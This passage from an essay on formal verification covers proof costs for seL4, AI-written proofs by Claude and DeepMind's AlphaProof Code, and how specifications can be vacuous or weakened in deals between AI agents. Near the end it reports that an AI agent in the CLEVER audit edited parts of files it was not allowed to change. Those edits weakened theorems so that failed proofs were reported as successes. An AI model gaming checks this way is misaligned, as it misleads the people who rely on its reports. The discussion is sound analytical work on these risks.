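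Even with well-structured code, Klein thought it infeasible to prove the functional correctness of systems with millions of lines. He proposed designing such systems so that they don't need a full proof. His example is a device that connects a terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. It contains copies of Linux with around a million lines of code each. Nobody verifies these copies, and the analysis assumes they are hostile. seL4 keeps them apart, and the only other component that has to be trustworthy is a manager of about 2,000 lines. Whenever the user changes networks, the manager shuts down the copy of Linux that had access to the old network and starts a fresh one.

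The arrangement resembles the escrow, with the Linux systems in place of the learned agents. A similar design has also withstood attack. Boeing built a version of its Little Bird helicopter that can fly without a pilot and uses seL4 to separate the critical software from the rest. In a programme run by DARPA, an American military research agency, professional attackers were given full control of a Linux system inside the helicopter's computer. According to Klein and colleagues, they could not break out of it to affect the rest of the system, although the same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the programme's vehicles.

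Proof costs fall more slowly than a square law would suggest as programs get smaller, because every project has some fixed costs. The smallest system in Heiser's data has 500 lines of code and 5,000 lines of proof. At the seL4 team's pace, one expert would need four months to write that much proof, which would cost about $46,000 at the labour costs in the 2014 paper. That is far too much for a single swap of two modest datasets, but if companies used the same escrow program for 10,000 swaps, it would add less than $5 to each. Even with people writing the proofs, then, agents could afford to rely on small, standard verified programs, but not on mutual proofs about hundreds of thousands of lines of their own code.

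### Keeping a proof up to date

After any change to a verified program, the old proof may not cover the new version. The seL4 team has dealt with this since 2009, and runs all its proofs automatically after every change to find which parts no longer hold. Klein and colleagues recorded how long some of the changes took. The times in the table are for one person.

| Change | Time to write | Time to re-prove |
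|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | 1 day | 2–3 days |
| A new call that combines several existing ones | 1 day | under 1 week |
| A new method of scheduling | not given | 9 months |
| Reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message | not given | about 1 year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several months | 1.5–2 years |

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much proof work a change requires. Adding reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code, but re-proving the kernel took 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, but now it did so in the middle of sending a message, which broke several invariants. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces was a much larger change. It modified 12% of the Haskell prototype and added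 another 37%, but the existing invariants needed only minor adjustments. Most of the work came from new invariants, which the team had to prove for the whole kernel.

The proof also saved some work. Programmers didn't have to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, and fixing such bugs is a large part of maintaining most software. In one case, the invariants showed that a single line could replace a 20-line optimisation.

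The effort of re-proof is hard to predict. Gerwin Klein (2015) told the seL4 mailing list that predicting it was "a bit of a black art". Many cases were easy to estimate, but a change to something central could invalidate much of the proof, so the team tried to choose changes that suited the existing design. Klein considered updating the proofs significant work, but thought the team could keep up with it. Anyone who wanted a verified feature that wasn't already on the team's agenda had to fund it.

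As a result, the verified kernel lags behind the experimental one. By 2014, the fastest verified way of sending a message took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the best unverified version. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but could not be sure it would be worth the effort. An AI company would face the same choice more often. If it updates its agent's code every month and re-proving the code after a central change takes a year, it must either hold back the update or run code its partners have not verified.

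New hardware also requires new proofs, particularly for a kernel, because processors manage memory in different ways. The original proof was for one type of 32-bit Arm processor. In a 2021 comment under *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code*, Heiser estimated that the functional correctness proof for 64-bit Arm still needed "a few person-years" from specialists, and said it was not yet fully funded. The company Proofcraft later finished that proof and then proved integrity and confidentiality too, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Coverage is still uneven. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) lists 29 platforms that seL4 runs on. Five use RISC-V processors, and a year earlier the proofs had covered only one of those five.

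The proofs sometimes need updating even when the kernel stays the same. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Engineering* mentions that the team updates them for new releases of Isabelle. The proofs have also grown as the team has proved more properties on more hardware, from 200,000 lines in 2009 to 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications by 2014, and later to more than 700,000. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, compares the scale of such projects to that of large software engineering projects.

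Researchers have tried to automate some of this upkeep, which they call proof repair. In one approach, developed for Rocq by Talia Ringer and colleagues, a person fixes one broken proof. A tool then compares the old and new versions and looks for a patch that will also fix other proofs that broke for the same reason. This is useful when the old theorems are still true in a slightly different form, for example after a programmer has rearranged a data structure.

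Reply capabilities caused a harder problem. Some of the conditions the team needed for the new code turned out to be false, so there was no proof to repair. People had to find new, true invariants and prove them for the whole kernel. A company that updates its agent may likewise find that the promise it proved last month no longer holds, and have to change either the agent or the promise. Where the promise still holds, AI has begun to take over the routine work. *Proofs Promptly*, by Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, describes AI agents that port and refactor code along with its machine-checked proofs.

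## How AI provers have changed the cost of proof

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind lf-lean, published the results of a project in which Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks. At the seL4 team's pace of 15,000 lines per person-year, that would have taken people 12,000 person-years. An earlier version of Anthropic's coding agent could already complete many difficult proof steps, but an expert still had to manage the work, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*.

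The new proofs differ from seL4's in what they cover and what they guarantee, so we can't work out from line counts the cost of a proof that one company might show another.

### Turning a test into a theorem

The project started from tests that programmers had already written. A fuzz test feeds random bytes to a piece of software and reports a bug if the software crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. A typical one, for a library that reads documents, might take a few lines of C:

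```
int fuzz_test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Document *doc = parse(data, size);
    if (doc) free_document(doc);
    return 0;
}
```

Anthropic and Theorem replaced the test with a theorem about the compiled program:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
    every run of the program on that input exits normally
```

No fuzzer could try every case, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem also rules out memory-safety errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and failures of assertions, which are conditions that a programmer writes into the code and expects always to hold. Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

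Because the theorems came from existing tests, nobody had to write a new specification for each library. Theorem Labs had used a similar shortcut in lf-lean, where models translated programs from Rocq to Lean. People defined one generator that produces the statement to prove for each task, so their work didn't grow with the number of tasks. The company reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. A marketplace for AI agents could define a similar generator for a standard promise, such as "this escrow releases both files or neither", and use it to produce the theorem for each new escrow program. A promise written for a single deal would still need its own specification.

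If one input crashes the program, the theorem is false, so the attempts at proof also exposed bugs. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language news item *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the XML library libexpat, for example, certain inputs could overflow a buffer. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem applies to the repaired version, not the one people had been running. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes and the specifications for those it could not prove.

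A guarantee that a program exits normally is weak, because an escrow could meet it by accepting both files, releasing neither and shutting down without an error. Two smaller results in the same project were stronger. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and real Python. OpenNET reports that they agreed 99.95% of the time, which leaves about 850 mismatches, all known edge cases.

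Each no-crash theorem also holds only for a single-threaded program running on a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. The program must contain all its code in one file, but most real programs load shared libraries when they start (dynamic linking). If A's program did this in the dataset swap, its behaviour would depend on the libraries installed on A's server at noon, and the proof would not cover those libraries.

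### 1,600 lines of proof for a line of C

cJSON is a small C library that reads data in the JSON format. One of its entry points has 391 lines of C and about 630,000 lines of proof, a proof-to-code ratio of about 1,600. The ratio for seL4's refinement proofs was 19, and they established a much stronger property.

Much of the difference comes from code not counted in the 391 lines. The original seL4 proof assumed the compiler was correct, whereas the cJSON proof covers the whole compiled program, including its startup code, the memory allocator, and whatever else it uses from C's standard library. A bug in any of these could crash the program, so the proof has to cover them all.

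Machine instructions are a fairer unit of comparison than lines of C. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. If a line of C compiles to about five instructions, seL4 needed nearly four lines of proof per instruction, and the gap between the projects falls from about 85-fold to about ninefold. On the same assumption, 391 lines of C would account for only about 2,000 of the 18,000 instructions.

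Part of the remaining gap probably comes from working on machine code, which lacks the names, types and structure that help people and models reason about source code. Claude also had little reason to keep its proofs short.

### Whether length still matters

The length of a checked proof should hardly matter because nobody has to read it, but the programmer Adam Langley (2026) notes two exceptions in *We have proof automation now*. People have to structure long proofs carefully if they want to repair them after the code changes, and some proofs make the checker use vast amounts of memory. Langley tested AI provers by building a decompressor for the Zstandard format in Lean. In these limited tests, language models avoided overloading the checker.

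Cheap proofs also weaken the first exception. If a model can prove a program correct from scratch for a few thousand dollars, the program's owner can replace the old proof after a change instead of repairing it. A new proof attempt does not help when the change has made the old theorem false, as happened with some of seL4's invariants.

The length of a proof does affect a partner who has to check it before a deadline. If A sent B the cJSON proof and B had an hour to check it, B's computer would have to get through 175 lines a second. Checkers can finish files of this size, since Lean checked a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem about twenty times as long. The proof would also be easy to send. At an average of 50 characters a line, it would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the datasets themselves. In the theory of program games, a DUPOC that accepted such a proof would need a budget *k*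 of about 30 million characters, well below the billion that Critch and colleagues use as an example.

B also has to decide whether to trust the statement and the model of the computer. This takes human time unless B has already accepted them, and Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal illustrates how much there can be to read.

### Signal's promises in machine code

DeepMind announced a system called AlphaProof Code in November 2026. As Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe in *AlphaProof Code*, the work has four parts:

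- A person guides an AI agent that writes the specification in Lean.
- A formal model of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set, defines what each machine instruction does.
- A team of AI agents searches for proofs without human help.
- A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the specification that people approved, so the agents cannot make their job easier by changing the theorem.

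They applied it to libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. Two people first use a handshake called PQXDH to agree on a secret key, and a method called the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. The proofs establish that an attacker who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages (forward secrecy), that the conversation becomes private again some time after such a theft (post-compromise security), and that messages come from the person they appear to come from.

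Some of these proofs are symbolic, meaning they assume that encryption cannot be broken without the right key. Others are computational and assume only that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker with limited computing power. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, while a symbolic proof covers the handshake's secrecy against a future quantum computer.

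According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, these are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. However, the verified program is a small command-line tool linked with libsignal, and it only sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. The proofs don't cover the rest of the library or key generation.

The work took four weeks. The agents marked about 1% of the codebase for people to examine more closely. To test whether the theorems could catch real mistakes, the team put two historical bugs back into the program and obtained machine-checked proofs that each one violated a symbolic security theorem.

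The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model, or 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), puts the proof at "over three million" lines, which is another reason not to rely much on line counts. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 130 hours to read the trusted part. A company could not do that in the hour before a swap, but it could do it once for a processor model that thousands of later proofs use.

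Signal's guarantees are closer to a commercial promise than "this program does not crash" is, but they protect two people who both follow the protocol from an outsider trying to read or forge their messages. In the swap, B's problem is that A may not follow the protocol. A verified messaging library would keep competitors from intercepting the datasets, but A could still fail to send one.

Most servers use x86 processors, which have a much more complicated instruction set than RISC-V or Arm. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began working on formal verification of x86 programs in mid-September 2026. By the end of October, they had a Lean proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process, from launch to exit. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes this is the first published proof of its kind.

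Much of the difficulty comes from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. It chooses different versions of its functions for different processors, and many of these are heavily optimised machine code. The function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the library that Anthropic used and 316 in the glibc version that Zellic had to verify. The resulting theorem assumes one particular model of processor and does not rule out the program crashing while glibc is starting up. Leip expects the processor model and the checker to be built once and reused in every later proof.

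### What a proof costs in model calls

The cost of proving one statement with a model varies enormously. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects prices for several AI provers, including its own, AoA.

| Prover | Problems | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| AoA, with GPT-6 Sol | miniF2F, mostly school-level competition mathematics | $0.17 |
| AxProverBase | several benchmarks | $12.60 on average |
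| Numina Lean Agent | the 2025 Putnam, a university competition | about $50, up to $1,000 for the hardest |
| Aleph | earlier Putnam problems | $68 on average |
| Archon | research-level mathematics | $975 on average |

Xu and colleagues use the second of these prices, $12.60 per goal, to estimate what proving seL4 with AI would cost. Verifying its roughly 10,000 lines of C involves proving about 70,000 separate statements, called proof goals. The project's history contains about 140,000 different goals, because the team kept revising its specifications and code. The estimate is about $0.9 million for the smaller number of goals and $1.8 million for the larger. The seL4 team's labour cost about $3 million by the 2014 figures, so on this estimate AI would save a lot of money but would not change who can afford a proof.

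The estimate is probably too high for most goals. AxProverBase's price is an average over mathematics problems chosen for their difficulty, and many of seL4's goals are routine facts about pointers and lists. But the estimate may be too low for a few goals, because AxProverBase solved only 54% of the Putnam problems and a correctness proof is incomplete until every goal is proved.

AoA lowers the cost of proof by representing the proof as a tree. Most provers write a proof as text, run the checker, and look up each error by its line number. Every edit shifts the later lines, so the model has to find its place again, and each request usually includes the whole conversation so far. In AoA, when the model adds a step, such as splitting a goal into two cases, the new goals appear as branches below it, each with the facts available for proving it. The model also leaves small logical steps to conventional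 automatic provers, which are better at them. On problems that both systems solved, AoA cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than Amazon's agent for Isabelle. It also solved 89.2% of the problems in NTP4VC-Pearl, a benchmark of goals from program verification.

CoCo-Prover saves money by varying how much effort it spends on each goal. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) observe that most goals in a software proof are routine, but a few hard ones often decide whether the whole proof succeeds. Their system first tries rules that need no model. It can then ask a model for a direct proof, look for a helper lemma that several goals can share, or abandon an approach that has become too expensive. This made it up to 30.9% cheaper than the best alternative they tested. On Vero, a benchmark built from whole code repositories,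 it solved 60.5% of the tasks within the spending limit, more than any competitor. Because the other two fifths went unsolved within that limit, multiplying an average price by the number of goals is not a reliable way to estimate the cost of a proof.

### The price of a guard program

Suppose a guard of 2,000 lines stands between an agent and its tools. That is about as long as the trusted manager in Klein's design for the two secret networks. The following prices assume that the guard costs as much per line to verify by hand as seL4 did and has the same seven proof goals per line. That makes 14,000 goals, or 28,000 if the specification and code go through as many revisions as seL4's did.

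| Basis | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, at the cost of the first seL4 | 2,000 × $362 | $724,000 |
| By hand, at the team's forecast for a repeat | 2,000 × $127 | $254,000 |
| Model calls at AxProverBase's price | 14,000 to 28,000 × $12.60 | $176,000 to $353,000 |
| Model calls at AoA's price | 14,000 to 28,000 × $0.17 | $2,400 to $4,800 |

The prices for hand-written proofs include writing the code and the specification, while the other two cover only the proofs. Those for hand-written proofs may also be too high for such a small program. If effort grows with the square of size, the guard's refinement proofs would take about seven person-months, or $81,000. Time and expertise were also obstacles. Kleppmann estimates that seL4's proof took half a person-day per line of code, a rate that would mean 1,000 person-days for the guard, and guesses that only a few hundred people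 in the world know how to write such proofs.

The lowest price is based on problems that AoA solved every time, but a guard will have some harder goals. If 1% of its 14,000 goals each cost as much as one of Archon's research problems, those 140 goals would cost $136,500 and raise the total from $2,400 to about $139,000. The price of the proof therefore depends much more on the number of hard goals than on the cost of a typical one.

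*A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) provides some evidence for the low end. Traytel asked Claude to use Isabelle to formalise a new theorem in financial mathematics, a field Traytel did not know. Traytel mostly encouraged Claude to keep going and occasionally suggested looking for existing definitions. The work took three weeks and more than 100,000 lines, on a subscription that Anthropic had launched at $100 a month. This comes to about a tenth of a cent per line. At that price, the guard would cost about $3,200, even with cJSON's ratio of 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. The comparison is loose because the theorem was not about software and a flat subscription may not cover the cost of the computing used.

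The cost of writing a specification comes on top of every machine price. seL4's specification took half a person-year to write, and at the same effort per line, the guard's would cost about $16,000. When the proofs cost $2,400, the specification is by far the larger expense. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifying and modelling software. Reviewing what the models produce also costs money. In Andrews and Zhang's *Formalizing CPython* (2026), AI agents are formalising the standard Python interpreter. A separate agent reviews each function and its proofs, and one file went through nine rounds of review.

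At AoA's lower price, a guard costs about $18,000 including the specification, or less than $2 per deal over 10,000 deals. With the 140 hard goals, it costs about $155,000, or $15.50 per deal. Small companies could also afford such a program at these prices, and a single valuable contract might justify writing one.

### What would settle the dispute over cost

Supporters of mutual proof need the price to stay low for much larger programs. A learned agent might sit inside 300,000 lines of ordinary code. At seL4's seven goals per line, that code would have 2.1 million goals, and proving them at 17 cents each would cost about $360,000. If the number of goals instead grows with the square of the program's size, as the studies of hand-written proofs suggest it might, there would be 63 million goals and the proof would cost $10.7 million. A company that updates its agent every month might pay much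 of this again with each update.

The projects of 2026 do not show which kind of growth to expect, because Anthropic and Theorem verified many programs of moderate size, mostly for the same weak property. Size also still seems to cause trouble. According to slides for a June talk from the Lean project (2026), generating proof goals from code inside a proof assistant "has not scaled so far" in Rocq or Lean.

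*Please measure verification burden* asks researchers to report how much more work it takes to prove a program correct than to write it, counted for example in tokens. To test this directly, somebody with no stake in the result would choose perhaps thirty programs in advance, from 1,000 to 300,000 lines long, and fix a full correctness specification for each. The programs would need to have no published proofs, so that a model could not have learned the proofs in training. The AI companies would then report all the resources they used, including failed attempts, abandoned programs and hours of human help, and would re-prove each program after every real update for a year.

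If verifying the largest programs cost at most two or three times as much per line as verifying the smallest, cost would no longer be a serious objection to mutual proof between ordinary programs. If the price per line rose in proportion to program size, a 300,000-line program would cost 300 times as much per line as a 1,000-line one, and companies would have good reason to verify only the escrow or the guard. They would also have reason to do so if no model could finish the proofs for a large share of programs at any price.

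## The gap between what is proved and what was promised

Proofs that take little effort still don't help B if the theorem describes something other than what A promised. B can use Lean to confirm that the theorem is true, but must also find out whether it applies to the software and machines A actually uses, and whether A could satisfy it and still break the promise. Existing verified systems give some evidence on both questions.

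### What seL4's proof takes for granted

The seL4 team publishes the assumptions behind its proofs. The current list, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, includes the following:

| Part | What the proofs assume |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | The hand-written lines, about 340 on Arm, are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, so they don't affect what the kernel does |
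| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct starting state |
| Virtual memory | The team has found every condition needed for the kernel to see memory normally |
| Other devices | No device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel |
| Side channels (confidentiality only) | The model includes every way in which information can leak |

In 2009 the list of assumptions also included the C compiler. For some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled kernel does what the C code does, if the kernel is built with the right compiler settings. The tool relies partly on two solvers that give less assurance than Isabelle, so an assumption remains, but it is smaller than the one it replaced. The team also proved an older version of the boot code correct down to a detailed executable specification, but the current proofs don't cover boot code.

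The team knows the last assumption in the table is false. The confidentiality proof covers leaks through data the kernel stores, but not through the time operations take. If an escrow ran on seL4 next to a program owned by A, A might learn something about B's file by timing the escrow, without contradicting the theorem.

The specification has also improved. In 2009 Klein and colleagues said they had not proved seL4 secure, because they would first have needed to define "secure" formally. Later work formally defined two security properties, integrity and confidentiality, and proved that the specification satisfies them. Even so, the seL4 project warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

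Klein and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to look for a weakness in the proof's assumptions to break the kernel's proved properties. B therefore no longer has to search 7,500 lines of C for a flaw, but it does have to check those assumptions.

### Where the bugs in verified systems were

Two groups of researchers have looked for bugs in verified software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. They read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted writes to disk. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they found 16 bugs in all.

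| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide a second command inside the first by including a line break |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a sample program repeated the condition that led to it, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed |
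| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The other specification bug led experts to disagree about what IronFleet's published guarantee meant. IronFleet's servers were supposed to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice. Fonseca and colleagues switched off this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, and that the property they had claimed, linearizability, did not include "exactly once" as they understood it.

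In the earlier study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions printed. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Fonseca and colleagues count 11 of those bugs in CompCert, the verified compiler.

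One CompCert bug affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the compiled program treated it as false. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which reads C code. Two more came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor, which allowed a number too large for its 16-bit field. The rest were crashes. Yang and colleagues found bugs in every other compiler's middle section, which optimises the program, but none in CompCert's. They tested CompCert's development version for about six years of processor time without finding a program that it translated wrongly.

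After CompCert's developers added 64-bit integers, Csmith found several cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error, according to a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. CompCert's theorem allows this because it covers only translations that the compiler completes. Similarly, a proof that A's agent never sends the wrong file would still hold if the agent sent nothing.

These studies give good grounds for optimism. Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none, while the bug trackers of four widely used unverified systems recorded 12 in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues don't compare the totals directly because the unverified systems are much larger. Jones (2017) objected in the mailing-list thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that the fair comparison is with software checked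 by other methods for the same money, which neither study attempted. But the bugs in the verified systems were at least easy to locate, because the code, specifications and tools at the edges of the proofs came to only a few hundred lines. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in the part that connects it to the network.

Sceptics can reply that neither study involved a dishonest programmer. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a bug in a verified component survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake. Honest programmers produce such a match only by accident.

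Even the escrow has similar limits. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. If the escrow crashed after sending B's file to A but before sending A's file to B, A would have both files.

### How well AI models write specifications

Companies that make many different promises will want AI models to write the specifications. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, tests this skill. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. The model writes its own specification from the description, then tries to prove that the two specifications are equivalent.

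Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on CLEVER, using models that have since been replaced. They called a specification "valid" if the agent, after comparing it with the reference, judged it a fair reading of the description, and "accepted" only if the agent proved it equivalent to the reference. The table shows the share of problems on which an agent succeeded in at least one run.

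| Model | Valid, all 161 | Accepted, all 161 | Valid, 80 with a sound reference | Accepted, 80 with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 41.6% | 97.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 37.3% | 91.3% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 28.6% | 78.8% | 55.0% |

Most of the gap between Claude's 98.8% and 41.6% comes from mistakes in the references. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 15 cases, the person who wrote the reference put "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". The same mistake would turn "if B's file arrives, A sends its own" into "B's file arrives and A sends its own", which A cannot guarantee.

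On these problems Claude wrote better specifications than people did, although its validity score is based on its own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues checked for evident errors. But each problem concerns a single function. If a promise had ten clauses, each with an independent 97.5% chance of being right, all ten would be right about 78% of the time.

Trying to prove a program correct is an unreliable way to find a bad specification. Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 problems with a flawed reference or helper function. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 where the flaw probably made the specification too weak, but on only 21 of the other 64. The proof fails when a requirement is impossible, which alerts people to the problem, but a missing requirement makes the proof easier.

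Models do worse on larger systems. In one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked Claude to specify how the database etcd carries out Raft, a protocol for keeping servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Leading models' specifications in that benchmark scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real code.

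Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, made their argument about the bottleneck in response to a post by Boris Cherny of Anthropic. Cherny had asked Claude to formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they object to treating such a run as proof that the code is correct when a model has written the description of the code, the specification and the proof, and nobody has reviewed the first two.

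They add that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem. Something similar happened in early runs of the CLEVER audit, where Kimi often edited parts of the file it was not allowed to change, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits caused failed attempts to be reported as successes, until Sosso and colleagues added a check that restored the original text.

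### Specifications that anything satisfies

A specification is vacuous if it is true for reasons that have nothing to do with the program. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues that includes deliberately wrong steps of mathematical reasoning. One step claims that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. A model trained to translate mathematics into Lean produced this statement:

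```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ means x is a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any statement follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will accept a proof of the false claim.

In the swap, B might ask for a proof that A's agent sends its file whenever B's file arrives before noon. Suppose the specification, several pages earlier, defines arrival as the moment A's server finishes its daily virus scan, which always ends at 12:30. Then no file can arrive before noon, so the theorem is true even of an agent that never sends anything.

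The conclusion can also be trivially true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) starts from the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches a maximum, so some point is at least as high as every other. Reversing the order of the quantifiers gives "for every point, some point is at least as high", which is true because every point is as high as itself. Both versions compile and have proofs, so a reader can't tell from a successful proof which one the model wrote.

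Specialists miss these mistakes as well. According to its abstract, quoted in *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), the CLEVER benchmark avoids specifications that allow vacuous solutions. The audit found at least five reference specifications with a trivially satisfied part. It also found two cases in which Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference only because no program could satisfy either one. Two companies could likewise prove that their specifications agree when both are worthless.

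Models may also change the meaning of a statement while trying to make it compile. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed a system's translations of students' proofs into Lean. They judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones, often because the system had repaired the student's mistake. *FaithformBench* found that all four specialised models it tested also made such repairs, and that general-purpose models did so far less often. If a contract contained a loophole, such a system might close it in the Lean version, so the theorem would differ from the text the companies had signed.

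### "I will not pass on your data"

Suppose that the swap has gone through and A has B's dataset, D. A promised not to pass it on, and B wants that promise as a theorem. Let M be the set of messages that A's systems send to anyone outside the company. The simplest version is:

```
for every message m in M:
    m ≠ D
```

A can delete one record and sell the rest, because the message it sends is then not equal to D. B's second version protects each record:

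```
for every message m in M and every record r in D:
    m does not contain r
```

Now A can encrypt the records and give the buyer the key, or round every number to the nearest ten, without any of the original records appearing in a message. This version is also too strict in one way, since A would break it by publishing a fact it already knew that happens to be in D.

The third version compares what A would send in two situations, because a list of forbidden texts could not cover every way to rewrite a record. Let M(D) be the messages A would send if B's dataset were D and everything else stayed the same, and let allowed(D) be the facts about the dataset that A may reveal.

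```
for all datasets D and D′:
    if allowed(D) = allowed(D′), then M(D) = M(D′)
```

If two datasets differ only in facts that A must keep secret, A's messages have to be identical for both. This rules out sending encrypted copies of those facts or rounded versions of secret numbers. If the rule applied to every pair of datasets, A's messages could not depend on the data at all. A could not even use the data to set its prices, so it would have little reason to want it.

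A can now breach its commitment through the facts that `allowed` permits. Suppose A may reveal the average spending of any group of at least 50 customers. A buyer asks for the average of 100 customers, which is $52, and then for the average of 99 of them, which is $50. The first group spent $5,200 and the second $4,950, so the remaining customer spent $250. The buyer can repeat this for each customer and recover everyone's spending, even though A has sent only permitted answers. B could insist on a shorter list of permitted facts, but every fact removed makes the data less useful to A.

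All three versions also depend on what counts as a message, which excludes a disk that an employee takes home. Dickson described this kind of gap between model and world. The third version would also take a lot of work to prove, because it resembles seL4's confidentiality property, which took far longer to prove than integrity. And M includes everything that A's learned agent writes to outsiders, so the theorem would have to cover the agent's neural network unless a smaller program controlled what the agent could see or send.

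### Agreeing on a specification

Even honest companies may formalise the same promise differently. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, point out that formal statements take their meaning from the surrounding material and from unstated conventions, which two companies may not share. One CLEVER problem requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether a single-digit month is acceptable. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write up to four specifications for each problem it had not yet matched under guidance, covering every reasonable reading. It matched only 9 of the 24 such problems that had a sound reference.

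For agents that cooperate by proof, a mismatch in definitions can end the deal. B's program searches for a proof of one exact statement. If A's proof uses a different definition of "sends", it may be valid and still not prove that statement.

Sometimes the companies can resolve this by proving that one specification implies the other and adopting the stronger one, which satisfies both. In Claude's first run on CLEVER, 22 specifications differed from the reference in a defensible way. In 16 of these cases, one specification was stronger. In the other six, neither implied the other, so somebody would have had to choose between them.

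A dishonest company has a reason to bargain for the weaker version. A could offer the second version of its promise about B's data and say, perhaps truthfully, that the third is too expensive to prove. Suppose B gets 3 if A keeps the promise, −5 if A resells the data, and 1 without a deal. If a share q of the companies that ask for the weaker version intend to resell, B's average payoff from accepting is 3 − 8q, so B should accept only if q is below one quarter.

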